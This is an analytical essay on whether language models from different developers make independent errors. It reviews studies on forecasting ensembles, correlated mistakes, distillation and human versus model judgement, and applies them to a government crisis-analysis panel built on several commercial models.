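In 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop reported that officials would not explain in any detail how they had tested the models. The Pentagon still ended up "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, according to Michael, who called this reliance a mistake. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department refused the terms and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michael said the move to other suppliers was about 90% complete by September.

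The department has since signed up many more companies. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, issued under the administration's new name for the department, the War Department, lists SpaceX (now the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office dates the announcement to 1 May and quotes one of the department's aims, to "augment warfighter decision-making". The eight companies supply fewer than eight model families, because Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out servers. Staff have been able to choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work since 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

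Officials say these purchases protect the department from being locked in to one developer or relying on one that falls behind, and let it match models to missions. Michael said that people using Maven, Palantir's military targeting software, liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In these statements, officials never mention asking several models the same question and comparing the answers. They may do this in secret, but in public they have described only a system in which each user picks a model.

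One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. An office with that rule could not host a human-only channel.

### What has to differ between two families

The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research group, warns that systems built on different models can still form a monoculture, with the same gaps in reasoning. To judge that risk, a ministry needs to know each model's *lineage*, meaning its base model, its training data and any other model whose outputs it was trained on. It also needs to examine the setup in which each model answers.

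| Layer | How two families could share it | What a ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One developer builds on weights that another has published | Require suppliers to declare the base model |
| Training data | Both developers collect the same public web pages | Very little, beyond measuring error correlation |
| Another model's outputs | One developer trains on text that the other's model wrote | Require a declaration, and test for similar errors |
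| Later tuning | Both reward the answers that users like | Change the opinion stated in the prompt and see whether the answer follows |
| Search tools | One search index returns the same false article to both | Use separate indexes, or a file that staff have checked |
| Prompts | One official writes a leading question for both | Have two people write the prompts separately |
| Cloud host | One company's servers run both | Use separate hosts, including the government's own |

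The ministry controls the search tools, prompts and hosts, and could separate them fairly quickly. For everything else, it depends on what developers disclose. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and even a full set of weights does not include a list of the documents used in training. The models may also share hardware. As prue points out, most advanced models run on Nvidia chips, so one flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable several model families at once.

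Training on another model's outputs, called *distillation*, is the easiest link to miss because the product carries a different company's name. Developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a second model to produce similar ones. This can pass on the first model's mistakes along with its skills.

Some developers have documented this. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own R1 model. A panel of R1, an altered Llama and an altered Qwen would appear to draw on three developers, but the Llama and Qwen models would both have learned from R1.

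In other cases, one developer has accused another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The big American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a developer that does this has a reason not to disclose it. A developer can also train on another model's outputs by accident, since the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots.

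### Whether mixing models improves forecasts

In the first well-known result, from 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and four colleagues put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament to twelve models and took the median answer to each. As Douven recounts, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The models could not have seen the answers, because the events had not happened yet. But 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference, and the study did not examine which models helped.

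Aitchison and colleagues gave five models the same research on each of 113 tournament questions that were settled between May and July 2025, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. They then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team used every model except Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It combined two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting, and one each from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

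They measured each member's contribution by finding the best team without it. On their scale, answering 50% to everything earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, and leaving out the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, so these two were almost interchangeable even though rival companies built them. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were the least like the others'.

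This is stronger evidence for mixing models than for mixing developers. Two of the four models on the winning team came from OpenAI, and the extra training left one of them less like GPT-5 than Gemini was. A ministry might therefore get a useful addition to its panel by tuning an open-weight model itself. The gains were small, though, and the researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so part of its lead is probably luck. They give no margins of error and ask readers to trust the ranking more than the exact figures. They work for Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems.

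Douven used more models, fifteen from eight developers, and 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The models could not search the internet. For the main comparison, Douven used the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. Douven scored the forecasts by squared error, which gives 0.25 to a forecaster who always answers 50%.

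| Method | Squared error on the 94 questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the models | 0.313 |
| Small neural network that learns how to combine them | 0.264 |
| Formula with a learned weight for each model | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. But every individual model did worse than someone who always answered 50%, and the best combination did only slightly better. The weighted formula beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its lead came from a few large wins.

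The weights are more encouraging for a panel. Douven learned them from 160 older questions and found that they tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others', and were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so when one of them gave a higher probability, the combined forecast went down. It could be hard to explain to a minister why the estimated chance of attack fell because one model's estimate rose.

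Some of the improvement may come simply from making forecasts less extreme. Douven also found a formula that uses only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku and scores 0.243, nearly as well as the best method. It keeps every forecast between 27% and 73%, and moving overconfident forecasts toward 50% reduces squared error even if it adds no knowledge. But this can't explain all of the improvement, because moving every forecast toward 50% would not change their order. Given one statement that came true and one that didn't, the fifteen-model formula rated the true one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average.

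Douven also compared the models with Manifold's human traders. On the original 208 questions, the models' average forecast had twice the squared error of the market price on the date the newest model's training data ended. Those traders could follow the news and react to one another's bets over long periods, so we can't use the result to predict how six analysts would do in two days.

The largest of these studies, by Peng and colleagues, tested whether two weaker models can replace the strongest one, which a government may be unable to afford or to run on its own servers. They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and tested 1,121 pairs. With learned weights, 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one pair of weaker models that matched or beat the group's best model. But they identified those pairs after seeing the results, and only 28% of all pairs did as well, compared with 6% when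 the weights were equal.

A ministry choosing a pair in advance would therefore usually do worse than the best single model. But it wouldn't know beforehand which model was best, and 96% of the weighted pairs did at least as well as either member alone. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, and was 11 again with four or five. The study also counted GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini as different families, so it doesn't test models from separate developers. The method worked particularly well on financial questions, where even the best models were weak and had more room to improve. There was less room on political questions, which are closer to crisis analysis.

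Learned weights outperformed equal weights in both studies, but they may not suit a new crisis. Peng and colleagues split their questions at random, so they fitted and tested the weights on events from the same period. Douven used a harder test, fitting the weights on older questions and testing them on newer ones. But some models' training data contained the answers to some of the older questions, so the weights may partly reflect which models had already seen the outcomes. Neither study's questions resemble a decision about forty thousand troops made while the other side may be planting evidence.

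A ministry could write better questions itself, asking the panel every week whether a particular exercise will end on schedule or a particular brigade will return to barracks. Within a year or two it would have hundreds of scored answers about the neighbour. Until then, equal weights are the more cautious choice, because a simple average never does worse than its average member.

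## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Averaging the answers of several models helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different questions. Buying from several developers is meant to ensure this, but most researchers who have tested it found that a model's developer predicts little about which questions it gets wrong. Nearly all the tests used questions with known answers, such as exam questions, which are easier to score than crisis assessments and very different from them.

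### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excluded other questions because two good models often agree simply by both being right.

Researchers first looked at Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard that had recorded the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, when both models were wrong, the average pair picked the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

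In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and people rated a quarter of the same combinations. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the people's had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each used one of the models, picked at random, to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, but if one model underrated a good applicant, the others were likely to do so too. Several models could likewise miss the same warning sign in a crisis file.

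Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The 60% figure shows that a second model will often repeat the first one's mistake, but not that models are more alike than analysts are, because Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two people who were both wrong would match. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

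More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong. The estimate rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate, but by only 2 points if they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company almost 7 and a shared base architecture almost 8. A shared company or architecture therefore matters, but a government that buys the best model from each of several companies is still choosing models whose errors tend to match.

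### Two brands, one set of errors

One pair that stood out on Helm was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business-software company Writer. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. By comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one of them built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

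The researchers don't explain the match. One model may be derived from the other, both may be derived from a third, or the leaderboard's records may be wrong. Whatever the reason, a ministry with both models on its panel would have paid two suppliers for one opinion. If both models had concluded that the neighbour was only holding an exercise, the second model's answer would have added almost nothing to the first's.

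The match between the models showed up in their answers, and a few hundred test questions would have been enough for the ministry to find it. The ministry could not have found it from the brand names or the public documents.

### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel of models. The panel had nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, contradicted it or did neither. Analysts make a similar judgement when they decide whether a report supports a claim. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

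The nine models were worth 2.18 effective votes on the first set of 1,000 pairs, and 2.35 and 2.48 on two further sets. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were worth 1.99. On the first set, the majority verdict of nine independent judges with the same individual habits would have been right about 94% of the time. The models' actual majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On the next two sets, the best single model was right more often than the panel.

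The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different developers: Claude and Gemini (a correlation of 0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of only 0.44. When Kohli kept just the best model from each family, the panel's worth fell to that of 1.93 independent votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same sentences.

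A panel can be wrong even when it is unanimous, which is when leaders may be most tempted to trust it. On the first set, all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on the pairs that split the panel, 37% of which were wrong.

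Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt and changing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the panel's accuracy by nearly three points. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily, or estimating each model's error rate from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel with independent errors. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. Learned weights helped more in the forecasting studies, perhaps because a weighted average of probabilities can correct for overconfidence, unlike a vote between labels.

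In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation but a more reliable panel. At Amazon, they had models from seven families check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver", using three prompts for each model. The errors of these 21 judges correlated at 0.36 on average, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote still beat every individual judge, and an expert who audited 100 of the unanimous verdicts overturned none. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be up to 3%, and each audited verdict had already matched a label from the software that generated the data. Panels of three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

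The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A product description usually states the colour, whereas people disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs. In the border case, a unanimous panel would deserve more trust on what the intercepted message says than on what the troops will do.

### Why the human comparison is weak

Kohli also reported that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences, about twice as much as the models. This comparison is only weak support for the six analysts, for three reasons.

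Kohli did not compare any real person's answers with another's. The "annotators" were ten labels drawn at random for each sentence pair from the pool of 100. That treats everyone as an interchangeable stranger, so it can't show how alike the errors would be in a group who trained together, read the same reports and answer to the same minister. (The models also had a slight handicap, since the simulated panel had ten members and theirs had nine.)

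The comparison treated the people's majority answer as correct. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, it counted their misreading as correct and marked down any model that read the sentence properly. So it missed the mistakes most people shared, even though it was supposed to measure shared mistakes.

Random errors also make voters look independent. An annotator who is tired or in a hurry makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's, which lowers the correlation without adding any knowledge. Nine people who labelled every sentence at random would count as nine effective votes. Kohli's figure doesn't show whether trained analysts, working carefully on one question, would do better than the models.

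### Newer models

Many of these models are now out of date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the newest correlations, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two chatbot answers to the same prompt. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a second collection, about the safety of answers, they were right only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60.

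Both figures lie between Kohli's 0.39 and the 0.77 found on forecasting questions. They are imprecise, because a model that is right on 92% of 400 pairs makes only about 32 mistakes. The margin of error on the first figure runs from 0.42 to 0.68, but even at 0.42, three models are worth only about 1.6 independent votes.

Errors overlapped much less between strong and weak models. On the first collection, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

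A search found no measurements of error correlation for later models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. A ministry that wanted these models on its panel today would have to run the test itself.

### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that a whole panel fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model, fitted to how often each pair failed together, predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems.

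Suppose three channels assess four crises and each is wrong about two of them. In one version, a different pair fails together in each of the first three crises, and nobody fails in the fourth. In another, all three fail together in the first crisis because of a trap that none of them can see, and each then fails alone in one of the other three. Every pair fails together exactly once in both versions, so the pairwise figures are identical. But only the second version includes a crisis in which every channel is wrong and the leaders hear no dissent. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some may have had faulty answer keys, which make every model look wrong. The shortfall also grew with the number of models, so it should be smaller for a panel of three.

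Chen also found that joint failure on graduate-level science questions became more common, reaching 12.7%, when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. With a list, one model out of dozens can guess the right answer. Leaders facing a crisis get no list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably make a panel look safer than it is.

### What a change of family buys

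Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what a given correlation means for two channels that check each other. If the first is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, the second a fraction *q*, and their errors correlate at *r*, then:

both wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The share of cases that two models both miss is the overlap that would occur by chance plus the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each model misses 10% of real preparations for an attack. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss the same 1%. In the study, the errors of models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, which would raise the joint misses to 4.2%. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.26, and the joint misses would be 3.3%. The ministry could also reach 3.3% with two models from the same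 family if each missed 8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models from different families. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and trained simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second kind of classifier, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than the choice of families.

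Other studies have compared correlations within and across families.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, labelling sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models choosing the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, judging claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

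Switching to a different model family usually reduces shared mistakes a little. Some models are useful exceptions, such as Grok 4 in the forecasting study by Aitchison and colleagues, but a ministry can find them only by testing particular models against one another.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works during a crisis, when nobody knows the right answers. Staff ask each model to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "the neighbour has more fuel at the border than last month" and "the neighbour has less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In the study's text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the data. It can't expose the error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite,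 as they might after reading a planted message.

### Sameness in written answers

An analyst has to think of explanations as well as choose between them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied work like the first task, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They tested more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25, each of which answered every request 50 times. To score how similar any two answers were, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

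Answers from different models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers called this sameness an "artificial hivemind".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that the similarity scores are less striking than they look. The original study had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and these already scored about 0.7. Repeated answers by a single model to the same request still passed 0.8 two to three times as often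 as answers with different ideas did, but this doesn't settle how alike different developers' models are.

Researchers asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people often compare time to a river too. The researchers wanted a human baseline but dropped their pilot because they suspected that most of the paid volunteers had used a chatbot. People recruited for a human-only analysis could do the same.

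Choosing a popular metaphor isn't an error, so these results don't show that models would misjudge a crisis together. The danger for the border panel is that every model might offer the same two or three explanations for the fuel trucks and leave out the same alternative. Staff can try to counter this through their prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about a third of the answers that they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and nobody checked whether the unusual answers were good.

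Rough numerical estimates are also open answers, but they have a right value. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates, each from a different model, would be only as useful as 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from one model, whose errors correlated at 0.91, would be as useful as 1.1. If the border panel had to estimate how many days forty thousand troops could fight on the fuel shown in the satellite images, asking several models would be only slightly better than asking one repeatedly.

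### Where families do differ

Models from different developers differ sharply in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes refusals and partial answers. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that never guesses to 100% for one that always does.

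Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on an earlier and somewhat easier set of questions. The different questions make the exact gap uncertain, but they hardly explain a difference of 47 points.

This difference in guessing rates is valuable to the border panel. If the file doesn't show which brigade owns the field hospital, one model may name a brigade anyway while another reports that it can't tell. Staff then have reason to treat the first model's answer as a guess. But when both models guess, they may still name the same wrong brigade, so a wide gap in guessing rates is not evidence that their errors are uncorrelated.

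The trait also changes quickly between versions of the same developer's models. OpenAI's rate was 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, when Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 48%. A ministry therefore has to choose by version rather than brand, because one that chose Claude in late 2025 as its cautious model would now find Gemini far more cautious than it was then.

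Developers have shared an incentive to build models that guess. Most tests give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one, so a model that answers every question scores higher (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's recent figures suggest that a developer can overcome this incentive if it tries.

### Why the errors coincide

Part of the overlap could come from errors in the tests, because every good model is marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. That part seems to be small. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them barely changed the shared error. Hard questions could also make every model fail, but Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained less than 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first set of sentences and at most about a third on any set.

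When one company builds on another's weights, the common base model is a plausible cause of shared mistakes. The clearest sign of this is Kim and colleagues' finding that open models with the same architecture agree more often. A common base model can't be the main reason that GPT, Claude and Grok fail together, since their developers train separate base models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no detectable effect of belonging to the same model family after adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task.

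Shared training data, including text that rivals' chatbots wrote, would explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause of the hivemind but could not test it, because the companies don't disclose what they train on. The evidence fits this explanation but also fits others.

Similar tuning, in which developers all reward the same kinds of answer, is easier to test. Hossain and colleagues gave three small open models extra training of this kind, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That counts against the idea that such tuning always makes models more alike, but the training was brief, used about 200 examples and covered only one method, while the big developers tune their models far more extensively.

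The remaining explanation is that models converge as they improve, by learning the same correct things and keeping the same few misconceptions. This fits the high agreement among accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data and the contrast between leading and small models in Hossain and colleagues'. Strong models might also share errors simply because they have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and the correlation barely changed, but they measured difficulty by how small models did, and large models may find different questions hard. Their safety questions provide stronger evidence that difficulty isn't the cause, because the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones and still made many errors of every kind, yet GPT, Claude and Grok failed together.

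To separate these causes, someone would have to train large models that differ in one respect at a time, such as the data or the tuning, and compare their errors. Nobody outside the big developers could easily afford that. Convergence is still a reason for ministries to be careful with upgrades. Replacing all three models on the border panel with better ones would probably make each forecast more accurate, but it could also leave the panel with fewer effective votes, and staff who tracked only accuracy would not notice.

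## Whether people err differently from models

If leading models tend to fail together, the six analysts are worth having only if they fail at other times. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model received a question's title and background and returned a single number. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82 and those of the other two pairs at about 0.75, which gives the average of 0.77. Spiro says the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

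On those numbers, three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent votes, and three models 1.2. But Spiro took the human range from *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and doesn't say what the people in it were judging or how their errors were calculated. The calculation matters because Spiro's own method makes any two forecasters look alike.

### How luck makes forecasters look alike

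Spiro calculated the error on each question by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose two strangers forecast a series of coin tosses, and both give heads a 50% chance every time. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither made a mistake or knew of the other.

The same thing happens, less completely, with any uncertain event. A forecaster's error has two parts. One is misjudgement, the gap between the forecast and the probability that the evidence justified. The other is luck, the gap between that probability and what happened, and it is identical for everyone who forecasts the question. If two forecasters' misjudgements are unrelated and equally large, then:

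correlation of errors = variance of luck / (variance of luck + variance of misjudgement)

For coin tosses, luck has a variance of 0.25. If forecasters typically misjudge the probability by 15 percentage points, their misjudgement has a variance of 0.0225, and two forecasters' errors would correlate at 0.92. If the evidence justified 90% on every question, luck would have a variance of 0.09 and the correlation would be 0.80. Better forecasters look more alike on this measure because luck makes up a larger share of their error.

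Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084. That includes luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't escape, so the variance due to luck was probably no higher than 0.084. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16. Subtracting 0.084 from both this total and the part the models shared leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between their misjudgements. If luck played no part, the correlation would stay at 0.77, so the true figure is probably between the two. Three models would then be worth at most about 1.5 independent votes, which is still poor value for three contracts.

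The correction is crude. The models answered in 2025 and may have learned some of the outcomes in training, though the correlation was 0.78 without the 154 questions that looked most suspicious. The Metaculus crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the background text, so some of the models' shared misjudgement came from ignorance that people without access to the news would have shared.

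Luck also makes it hard to believe that the human range is comparable. If two people's errors correlated at only 0.2 on this measure, luck could account for no more than a fifth of the variance in those errors, unless the people tended to misjudge in opposite directions. Few forecasting questions are that predictable. The range probably describes another kind of task or another way of calculating errors, so Spiro's conclusion that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is unsupported.

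### Why experts agree with one another

There may be no single figure for how closely people's judgements agree. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of the agreement between two experts. In the model, agreement depends on the number of cues (pieces of evidence) the experts use, how strongly the cues are correlated, how sharply each expert distinguishes between cues, how much weight each cue gets, and how consistent the experts are. The correlation between cues was central.

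Suppose one analyst looks only at satellite counts of fuel trucks and another only at the volume of radio traffic. If each applies a simple rule consistently, their estimates will be correlated exactly as strongly as the truck counts and the radio traffic are. In most build-ups the two move together, so the analysts will usually agree even if they have read none of the same material. Careless analysts would agree less, but that kind of independence is useless.

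Broomell and Budescu studied agreement between experts' judgements, and experts sometimes agree because they are both right. Still, their result suggests that six analysts reading one file could resemble one another far more than 0.3 implies. It also suggests giving the human-only channel a different kind of evidence. Another set of truck photographs would add little, but grain prices in the neighbour's border towns might move independently of everything else in the file.

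### People and models on the same questions

A fair comparison gives people and models the same questions and scores them in the same way. In the cleanest example, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) showed people and image-recognition programs 4,800 distorted photographs of objects such as bears, boats and ovens. Holding the correct label fixed, they estimated the correlation in confidence between pairs. It was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs, but only about 0.4 for a person and a program.

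The people resembled one another in their errors about as much as the programs did. By the formula for effective votes, two people or two programs were worth about 1.2 votes, and a person with a program about 1.4. That favours mixing people and models over adding more of either. But these programs learned from labelled pictures, while language models learned from things people wrote, so their mistakes may be more like people's.

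In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neuroscience experts and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 read 100 pairs of research summaries and tried to pick the real one from each pair. GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. The models had trouble with the same pairs, while the experts struggled with different ones. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the people were slightly less accurate, as long as the method of combining answers took account of each member's confidence. This is encouraging for the six analysts, but the three models were different sizes of the same model, so we would expect them to resemble one another.

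*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of questions. The correlation was 0.22 on questions about the size of the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments, and 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench.

The 0.96 correlation deserves little weight. The people's average squared error was 0.51 and the models' was 0.45, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Telling the models to argue against the obvious answer cut their error to 0.22. Either the questions were very unusual or forecasts were matched to outcomes incorrectly. A matching error would affect people and models alike and raise the correlation, and luck would raise it further.

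Models can also copy human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people have often long been forecasting the same questions in public, so their estimates may be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches. A model that repeats a prediction market's price will repeat the market's mistakes. No market would price the contents of a classified file, but during a border crisis newspapers would publish many forecasts by retired generals, and a panel with internet access would read them. If the six analysts read them too, the same commentary would influence both the analysts and the panel. The ministry can prevent this by keeping commentary out of both files.

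Prompting can make a model's errors less like people's. On the survey experiments, telling the model to argue against the obvious answer moved the correlation between its errors and people's from 0.22 to −0.34, but it also raised the model's squared error by about a quarter. No other prompt Byun and Wilder tried turned the correlation negative on either set of questions.

### Biases that people and models may share

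People's and models' errors might vary differently from question to question and still be biased in the same direction, which correlation would not detect. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. To check whether people had the same bias before chatbots were common, Spiro compared the models with the Metaculus crowd on questions settled before November 2022.

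| Subject | Models' average overestimate (points) | Crowd's average overestimate before ChatGPT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 8 | 0 |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 7 |
| Health | 12 | −2 |
| Society | 17 | 13 |
| Technology | 25 | 25 |

The two columns correlate at 0.87. The crowd couldn't have learned its leanings from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models got theirs from people, through the text they trained on.

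The correlation is based on only five subjects and falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Much of it comes from technology, where the crowd answered only 16 questions. Without technology, the correlation across the other four subjects is about 0.55. Luck could also make the crowd and the models look alike, because Spiro scored them on many of the same events. If two of the 16 technologies failed to arrive when the evidence had justified expecting them, both would look about 12 points too optimistic. On about 60 later questions, the correlation fell to −0.28, but Spiro's test couldn't distinguish that change from chance either.

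The idea is plausible, though the evidence for it is thin. If most writers on military crises share the assumption that misled American analysts in 1973, a model trained on their work will probably underrate the chance of a reckless attack. An analyst who learned the subject from the same books will probably make the same mistake, even without using a chatbot, because the bias came from human writers.

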